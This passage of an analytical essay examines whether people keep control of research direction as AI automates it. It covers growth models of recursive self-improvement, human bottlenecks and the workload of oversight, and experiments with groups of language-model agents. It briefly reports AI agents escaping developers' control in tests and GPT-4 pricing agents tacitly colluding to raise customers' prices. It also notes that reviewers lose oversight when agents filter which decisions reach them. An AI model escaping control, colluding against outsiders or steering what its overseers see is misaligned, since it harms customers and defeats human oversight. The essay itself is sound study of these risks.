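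Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they estimated that freely available models were only months behind the best ones. They would rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They also recalled that the US government tried to restrict encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, before court rulings and executive decisions rolled the restrictions back. The encryption case shows that a government can lose control of a technology while programmers, judges and later officials continue to decide its course.

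The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, raised a different objection. He considers recursive self-improvement central to the dispute, and he argued that evolution never selected people for skills such as accurate forecasting, so machines may have plenty of room to surpass them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that human ability includes the tools people use, so better AI makes people more capable too. They added that a system can't remove outside obstacles to its power by improving its own design.

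The reply about tools has a weakness. In their original essay, they concede that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, though they expect few other fields to become like chess. If they are wrong, "people with AI" could describe people who approve whatever the machine recommends, and calling the combination human ability would not show who makes the choices.

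Their position became more conditional in 2026. Narayanan said in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" a break with the past occurred, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control in several tests, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, looked for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and people who saw a crisis in efforts to make AI systems follow human aims.

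By November they had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, in part to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change. They criticise AI executives who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume the same. But they also want to reform institutions that hold back useful technology. For example, if AI finds drugs faster, they would ask whether computer simulations could speed up testing.

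That proposal could save lives, but doctors judge results and regulators decide what to release during slow steps such as clinical trials. Removing the bottleneck could cut doctors and regulators out of these decisions, unless somebody designs the faster process to include them. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are partly human choices, and competition gives companies and governments reasons to remove those bottlenecks.

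### Technologies that made no decisions

Machines have often taken over work, and people have several times reversed a choice about technology, but history has almost no cases in which a technology made the choices. People decided which factories dynamos would power, and people negotiated the limits on CFCs in Montreal. They kept control of all six steering decisions partly because nothing else could make them.

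Automatic trading is the closest precedent for a loss of human control to machines. Computer programs were already trading shares in 2010, when American stock prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. Regulators responded with new rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. These rules worked to stop programs with a narrow task, in a market where everyone could see the prices, but we can infer little from this about systems that help to set the aims.

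AI agents have more freedom than trading programs to choose a course of action. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, calls this freedom "delegated discretion". He objects to describing agents as "going rogue", because that hides the responsibility of the company that gave them the freedom and set up the conditions. He is right that people made the first choice, but the developer doesn't know in advance every choice the agent will make, and this wasn't a problem on the same scale with any earlier technology.

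Stuart Russell asks how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves", as Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) reports. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people should prevent capable systems from gaining such power. We can't tell from past technologies whether that is possible, because none of them could seek power. Jedlička, who relies on historical examples more than anyone else in this dispute, warns of survivorship bias and says that societies have often escaped technological traps but might not escape machines with superior minds.

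The ozone treaty also depended on independent checks, which may be hard to reproduce for advanced AI. To check what companies were doing, scientists could use instruments that had no connection to the product they were investigating. People who want to check an advanced AI system may need another AI system to do it, perhaps one from the same supplier.

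## Economic models of research with less and less human input

Clinical trials and other slow steps keep people involved in decisions about technology, but they also delay research. The competitive pressure to remove people from those steps depends on how much faster research would go without human involvement. Economists study this speedup with an equation they first applied to purely human research.

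### An equation for ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995. Its standard form is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta A^{\varphi} R^{\lambda}.$$

- $A$ is the level of technology, and $dA/dt$ is how much it improves per unit of time. For AI software, $A$ can stand for algorithmic efficiency. If a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing, $A$ has doubled.
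- $R$ is research effort, originally the number of researchers.
- $\lambda$ describes what happens when more of them work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- $\varphi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. They can help, as computers help engineers to design computers, or they can leave only the harder problems, which economists call "fishing out".
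- $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta A^{\varphi-1}R^{\lambda}$. If $\varphi$ is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances, unless research effort keeps increasing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that $\varphi$ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

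In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. In the simplest case, the technology does the research itself, so that effort grows in proportion to it and $R = cA$. The equation then becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta c^{\lambda} A^{\varphi+\lambda},$$

and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\varphi+\lambda-1}$. Growth accelerates if $\varphi + \lambda$ is above 1 and slows down if the sum is below 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between the drag of diminishing returns and the push of self-improvement.

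Small differences in the sum lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the efficiency of technology is initially tripling every year. If the sum is 0.8, the yearly gain falls from threefold to about 1.7-fold within five years. If it is exactly 1, the tripling continues. If it is 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after about four and a half years, so the equation must stop being true before then.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. They are more interested in "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without more outside inputs such as staff or computing. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But machines could do this with a sum of 0.8, and each improvement would then take longer than the last.

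### Estimates for AI software

It is hard to measure $\varphi$ and $\lambda$ separately, but their combined effect is easier to estimate. While technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, $g_A$ and $g_R$,

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}.$$

This ratio is the return to research. When the ratio exceeds 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the technology. As long as $\varphi$ is below 1, this happens exactly when $\varphi + \lambda$ exceeds 1.

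*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes from studies of several kinds of software that the return is generally above 1. It gives roughly even odds that AI would accelerate its own software progress. It also describes how the process might fade, with the first generation of AI researchers doubling the performance of the next, but that generation improving its successor by only 1.5 times.

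Research effort may not grow in proportion to technology, however. More efficient training has to produce a more capable model, and the model then has to be more useful in research. Suppose effort grows as $A^m$, so that $m = 1$ is the proportional case. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}\, m > 1.$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the parts of this condition from public data. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On their estimate, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15%, because 4.5 such increases would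 roughly double research effort.

Nobody has measured that last effect properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of this period, but Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by about half, but the loop requires it to double.

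The 9% is probably too high as an average, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of research. But Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, which an average hides. Their threshold is also uncertain, because the estimates they cite for yearly gains in efficiency range from 2.5-fold for one stage of training large models to tenfold for the whole process of building them. The table shows how the threshold changes across these estimates if research effort still triples each year and everything else stays the same.

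| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the engineers' 9% would already be enough. The return to research could also be lower than estimated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and progress isn't, the return to research is below 1. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

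Looking at one laboratory at a time may also be a mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a model of this kind to several organisations that share improvements, and finds that the whole field can sustain an acceleration even if no single organisation could.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten laboratories, and that when one improves its methods by 1%, its own discoveries speed up by 0.7% and those of each other laboratory by 0.04%. A laboratory working alone falls short of the 1% it needs to keep accelerating. If all ten improve their methods by 1%, each one's discoveries speed up by 0.7 + 9 × 0.04 = 1.06%. If one laboratory stops, the remaining nine still reach 1.02% and continue to accelerate. If a second stops, the total falls to 0.98%, which is too low. In the multi-agent picture, a responsible developer could therefore halt its own research without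 stopping the acceleration.

### When people are the slow step

Even a strong loop can run into a bottleneck. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model development much more than others. They list data, computing and human labour among the inputs that could run short.

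The arithmetic is the same when people are the slow part. If a share $h$ of the work stays with people and the rest runs $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}.$$

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. However fast the machines become, the speed-up can never exceed $1/h$.

| Share left to people | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Upper limit |
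|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people keep a tenth of the work and machines do the rest a hundred times faster, the project goes only about nine times as fast. A 50-fold speed-up requires people's share to fall below 2% however fast the machines are, and to about 1% with machines of this speed.

This is a good reason to doubt that research will suddenly become a hundred times faster, but it also gives companies a reason to remove people. In the project that runs nine times as fast, human work takes up 92% of the remaining time. Making the machines ten times faster again would speed the project up by 8%, while halving the human share would speed it up by 83%. A manager under pressure from rivals therefore has much more reason to ask which human steps are necessary than to buy better machines.

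Even the five-day yearly review of research aims from the earlier calculation would eventually come under this pressure, because the review would limit the speed-up to a factor of 74.

Bottlenecks that don't involve people, such as slow experiments, help preserve human control because they make the delay from human decisions relatively small. If an experiment takes 90 days, a five-day review of the result makes each round about 6% longer, and few companies would abolish the review to save that time. If a simulation replaces the experiment and finishes in one day, the same review makes each round six times as long.

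It is unclear whether AI developers will keep that protection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. But economists don't yet know how many of those experiments better AI researchers could do without. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more broadly that AI can become good at solving problems in general only through slow and expensive contact with the real world. If that is right, people would have more time to deliberate, at least about systems meant for use outside the laboratory.

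### How much attention oversight takes

The number of decisions also matters. Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents, and each raises one decision a day that takes a person five minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 310 people on eight-hour days. If each agent raised a decision every hour around the clock, the company would need 7,500 reviewers, and more if they had weekends off.

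A large company could pay 310 reviewers, but it would find it much harder to keep up as the number of agents grew. Forethought estimates that cheaper and more plentiful computing was multiplying the number of AI systems companies could run by about 25 each year. If the number of agents in the example grew that fast, the company would need about 7,800 reviewers after one year and 195,000 after two.

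The company could instead ask its agents to refer only the most important decisions to people. If they referred one in a hundred, the company would need 75 reviewers instead of 7,500. But the agents would then choose what people see, and the reviewers would not see bad decisions that the agents had classed as routine. The reviewers could also inspect a random sample of the routine decisions, which would catch common mistakes more reliably than rare ones.

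Reviewers also need enough time for each decision, because haste can change what people choose even when the choice is still theirs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote after the real crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

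### Whether ideas run out first

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth and that its defenders haven't produced enough evidence for such growth. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a 1960 forecast that extended world population growth in the same way and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

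He also gives figures for fishing out. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer hardware doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold over that period. Companies kept up the pace by spending far more on research.

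These figures show that $\varphi$ is below 1, which the modellers accept, but not that $\varphi + \lambda$ is below 1. If progress continued at a steady pace while productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have grown 18-fold, or about 7% a year. Hardware capacity, measured the same way, grew by about 35% a year, so the return to research was around 5. Although ideas became much harder to find, the industry would easily meet the condition for acceleration if its hardware did the research and research effort grew in proportion to hardware capacity.

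A chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much semiconductor research, so $m$ was small for chips. Fishing out is therefore a weaker objection than Thorstad suggests. The uncertain part is how much more research a better AI model leads to, which Cunningham and colleagues could hardly measure.

Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. According to a summary of his paper, an algorithm can't run faster than its slowest component, so a single slow component could halt an explosion. Forethought replies that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics and medicine made no progress. With so much cheap thinking available, researchers could also design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations.

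Forethought calculates that a century of progress in ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort, rather than ten times, because researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas get harder to find. It then raises the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, total effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. The margin is large, but it rests on extending recent trends for many years, which Thorstad warns against. The calculation also averages progress across fields, so most of the gains could be in mathematics and do little for a patient with tuberculosis.

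In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases his chart of the loop's strength on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. The engineers' fourfold estimate implies that less than doubling the loop's strength would be enough.

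Much of that gap could come from the productivity figure. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. If that gain is spread over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Neither survey can resolve the question, because neither measured how much more research a laboratory completed.

Naam also argues that progress takes exponentially more money and computing, and that there is no sign of acceleration yet. In October he extended this argument to large groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, which discusses the diminishing returns to parallel research. One METR experiment supports his argument. METR spent more and more money on having agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but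 almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars, while further spending on human experts kept producing improvements. This was one narrow task, though, and newer models may get further before they stall.

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) collects opposing replies. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated in late 2025 without faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because METR relied on confidential data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. If METR is right, Naam is wrong that progress hasn't accelerated. He could still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because AI can speed up research well before the loop becomes self-sustaining.

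The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, compares AI research to mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. He expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one. By the bottleneck formula, that would make a project only about 8.5 times faster if people still did a tenth of the work. Patel's comparison is convincing for tasks such as making a training program run faster, where a test gives the answer within hours. It is less convincing for choosing between research programmes, since people may need years to find out which was better.

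Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. On the public evidence, his conclusion that the loop is still too weak seems more likely than not to be right, but his factor of five to ten is no more reliable than the survey answers behind such estimates.

### Speed without direction

All these models describe the speed of progress but not its direction. $A$ is a single number, so a cure for tuberculosis and a better advertising program are equivalent in the equation if they raise $A$ by the same amount. $R$ combines human and machine effort and does not depend on who chose the research. Cunningham and colleagues list the direction of technical change and the decision to automate research among the things they still have to add.

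They address the direction of progress in one respect, by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. Progress would then be fastest where machines can check their own results, as in software and mathematics, and slower in fields where results are harder to check. Technology would change direction because some problems had become easier to solve, even if companies and governments kept their old priorities.

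The strength of the loop also affects one of the six steering decisions, the allocation of resources. While the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, AI developers need more and more chips, electricity and money from outside, and people can refuse to provide them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A self-sustaining loop could keep accelerating in existing data centres, so refusing to build more would no longer be enough, and people would have to switch some off.

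People could lose control even if the loop were weak. Smith points out that AI is improving so quickly that it could surpass people in most fields at its present steady rate, without any explosion. Companies could hand over decisions along the way for the same reasons as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors, but even a laboratory with such systems could keep people in charge of the aims.

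*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore asks anyone who claims that AI is improving itself to specify how much people are still involved and where. The bottleneck formula includes only the amount of human involvement. Suppose two laboratories each leave 1% of the work to people and use machines that work a hundred times faster. People in the first laboratory spend that 1% choosing the aims and judging the most important results, while people in the second spend it approving purchases. Both laboratories work about 50 times faster than before, but people still steer the research only in the first.

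## Experiments with groups of AI agents

According to the multi-agent argument, a group of AI agents can move in a direction nobody gave it, even when each agent only follows its own instructions. Researchers can test this in the laboratory. The choices they study are mostly trivial, such as a letter of the alphabet or the price of an imaginary product, but they know exactly what they told each agent, which is rarely true elsewhere.

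### Conventions that nobody chose

People settle on greetings and slang without any authority choosing them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether language models do the same, using groups of 24 agents that all run on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent sees only its last five interactions and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

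Two agents with no history match one time in ten, so on average each loses 35 points. Yet every group came to use a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds of play across the group, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Agreement alone is not very surprising, because the agents earned points for matching and a simple mathematical model of word learning predicts it. But that model gives every letter an equal chance of winning, and in the experiments some letters won much more often than others. Sometimes the reason was obvious. When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups always chose A, which individual agents already preferred.

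A group could also develop a bias that its members didn't show at the start. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose between Q and M in 10,000 trials and picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction they picked M 56.3% of the time, and M usually became the convention.

Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to failure. When an agent failed to match its partner, switched letters and failed again, it went back to its first letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would miss this difference, but could find it by giving the agent invented histories. The bias was therefore already in the model, and the group brought it out. This is still a practical problem, because nobody can test every history that an agent might meet.

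The researchers then tried to overturn conventions that groups had already settled on, by adding agents that always used the other letter. In Llama 3 groups, these agents could overturn the weaker of two conventions when they made up 2% of the group, which is one agent in a group of 48. In Llama 2 groups, they had to make up as much as 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker convention without any of these agents. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%, but these results don't support any single figure for AI agents.

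Agents could settle on a standard form for trial data, as in the earlier drug-research example, the way these groups settled on a letter. But the choice of letter had no consequences, and nobody in the experiment objected to the result. The tipping results offer some reassurance, since people who disliked a weak convention could introduce a few stubborn agents to change it. The experiment can't show whether a convention would last once companies had written it into contracts, or once people had started to fight it. All four models are more than two years old, and each group used only one model.

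### High prices without an instruction

When AI agents set prices, the interests of their owners conflict with those of customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without suggesting that it cooperate with its competitor or mentioning that the competitor was a machine. The agents could see each other's past prices and write notes for their own later use, but couldn't exchange messages.

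The two benchmarks are the competitive price, 1.47, and the monopoly price, 1.92. When both firms charge 1.47, neither could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92 because that price maximizes their combined profit.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set included a reminder not to undermine profitability. The other included the statement that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both. With the statement about undercutting, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. They were considerably higher with the reminder about profitability and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

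The effect persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Prices averaged 1.79. Profits averaged 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. However, the researchers used only the instructions that had produced the higher prices, so the replication doesn't show how GPT-5.2 responds to the hint about undercutting. In a follow-up study they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

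The agents may have kept prices high partly because they worried about price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers reran the simulation from an earlier point with an agent's plans replaced by a warning about price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. But the notes contained 88,419 sentences in total, so written worries about price wars are unlikely to explain most of the high prices. The agents also tended to follow each other's price cuts and rises, which makes undercutting less profitable.

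This is the closest experimental match to the multi-agent argument. Each agent did what its owner wanted, and customers paid more even though nobody had told the agents to stop competing. The owners would have welcomed the higher prices, so the experiment shows a group of agents working against outsiders, not against the people who instructed them.

It also shows that owners can influence the outcome without being able to predict how. In economic theory, firms that care less about the future find it harder to keep prices high, because a price cut pays off immediately and the retaliation comes later. The researchers therefore told agents that earlier profits were always preferable to later ones. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 before to 1.685 in 12 runs with the new instruction, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

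Agents could also exploit high prices. An agent with the hint about undercutting earned more than a competitor with the reminder about profitability. A firm that wanted to beat its rival would choose the hint, and if both firms did, prices would fall, though not to the competitive level. The experiment didn't let firms revise their instructions this way. It also had only two firms, and high prices are usually harder to sustain among many.

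Agents may also influence what firms make. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between themselves. Such choices are more closely related to the direction of technology than pricing is, although the agents didn't invent any of the products.

These simulations leave out institutions that real markets have, such as competition authorities and courts. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have started to use generative AI pricing tools. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The 300 simulated periods can't show whether agents could keep prices high while regulators were looking for this behavior.

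### A shared taste for machine-written text

Agents that never interact can still push outcomes in the same direction if they share a bias. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which to buy. They did the same with abstracts of scientific papers, asking which paper belonged in a literature review.

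When choosing between a product described by GPT-4 and one described by a person, GPT-4 picked the one with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time. Human research assistants, who weren't told who had written each description, preferred GPT-4's in only 28% of cases. The gap was much smaller for abstracts, where GPT-4 chose its own 77% of the time and the assistants chose them 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues therefore claim discrimination against people only for products. Their human comparison was small, and they describe it as preliminary.

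The version published in 2025 added film summaries and used five models, each of which both wrote descriptions and chose between them. Żatuchin's re-analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), reports that every model chose machine-written product descriptions more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. Żatuchin, who also works at the firm Rankfor.AI, then checked whether each model favoured its own writing. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was to all the others, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The method would have had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 3.4 points, so any preference for a model's own text was small at most.

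An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues gave a very different figure, an advantage of about 15 points for a model's own text. But the models in that experiment answered questions using passages that they or other models had written. Żatuchin argues that the two experiments measured different things, because a model's own passage repeats claims the model would already make.

A preference shared by all models is a bigger problem for the multi-agent picture than each model favouring its own text, because in the second case the biases of rival models would partly cancel out. Shared biases add up, and a regulator who bought a checking system from a different supplier would probably get the same bias.

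The choices were also erratic. In a typical run for which records exist, the order of the two texts decided about 40% of the cases. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, which stops this habit from favouring either author but hides part of any real preference. Suppose a model takes whichever text comes first 80% of the time, and otherwise picks the machine-written one 90% of the time. Its measured preference is

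$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58,$$

which looks like near-indifference.

Even a moderate preference could have a large effect on research funding. Suppose a funder's agent compares proposals in three rounds, always matching a machine-written abstract against a human-written one. If it chooses the machine-written one 77% of the time, a proposal with a machine-written abstract would pass all three rounds 46% of the time, and one with a human-written abstract about 1% of the time.

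Scientists would soon notice and have a model write their abstracts, which would close the gap. They would then depend on AI to get attention for their work, which Laurito and colleagues compare to paying a tax. But the tuberculosis project would still have the same subject. A preference for a style of writing changes the direction of research only if it comes with a preference for certain ideas.

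### Similar answers to open questions

If models suggest the same ideas, asking several of them offers less choice than it seems to. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open questions to 25 models from different companies and collected 50 answers per question from each model. To score how alike the answers were, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1.

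Answers from the same model were very repetitive, with an average similarity score above 0.8 on 79% of the questions. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

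Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with unrelated questions makes the effect look larger than it is. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Jiang and colleagues do say that their unrelated pairs only give a sense of the scale.

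The critics also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These models behaved much like the older ones in mostly using the same image, with 80.5% of the 750 answers comparing time to a river. The critics reject the description of the answers as two groups, because only 14% used the weaver and dozens of rarer images also appeared. They also found that time was one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tried.

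Neither team put its questions to people for comparison. "Time is a river" is an ancient comparison, and a thousand human volunteers might have relied on it almost as heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out a hivemind.

If three agents from different suppliers each independently answered "river" 80.5% of the time, all three would give that answer in about 52% of cases, and someone who consulted them could mistake their agreement for confirmation. The same could happen with a question such as which disease deserves more money, but these experiments didn't test which research aims models would choose or compare their choices with those of human panels. An experiment that did both would be cheap and much more informative.

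The critics did find that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. So people can get a wider range of suggestions this way, at least while they still write the prompts and notice that the range is narrow.

### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues support their picture of many interacting intelligences partly with an experiment on the reasoning inside a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that reasoning models write while working towards an answer. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models not trained to reason in this way. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count how often the text contained questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them.

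DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions about 35 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same foundation, and changed perspective about 21 points more often. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for its longer reasoning. Gemini also divided the reasoning into separate "voices" with different personalities and expertise. To test this ability, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned the words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

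These counts show only that debate and good reasoning occur together. To test whether one causes the other, the researchers used a tool that separates the activity inside a model into thousands of distinct patterns. They picked a pattern that is active when surprise is expressed in conversation, as in "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

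Strengthening the surprise pattern ("Oh!") raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on 1,024 puzzles and produced more of all four conversational behaviours. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. This is good evidence that the pattern affects performance, but weaker evidence that debate does. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns raised accuracy only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening unrelated ones, so most of the gain seems specific to surprise. The stronger pattern also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. Anyone solving such a puzzle tries combinations and checks the totals, so the pattern may help mainly by making the model try again. The paper's statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, but this estimate depends on an AI model counting those habits correctly.

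They also ran this test on a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, not on DeepSeek-R1 itself. The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B is therefore correlational, although Evans and colleagues describe the link as causal.

The training experiments are more convincing about emergence. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its output began to include self-questioning and arguments between alternatives, although the researchers didn't reward these directly. Models first trained on example dialogues learned faster than models first trained on the same solutions written as monologues. After 40 steps, one model had reached 38% accuracy with dialogue and 28% with monologue. A model without this initial training eventually caught up.

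A single model can thus develop an internal debate that nobody designed, but a society of separate agents differs from such a debate in almost every respect that matters for control. The voices in a model share one network and one reward, and each can read everything the others have written. Unlike the pricing agents, they cannot keep secrets, spend an owner's money or gain by another's loss. They probably also share the faults of the model that produces them, and stopping one program ends their debate.

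## Who sets the direction when AI systems do research

AI companies are a likely place for control over research to pass to machines, since their staff use AI agents all day and are trying to automate much of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

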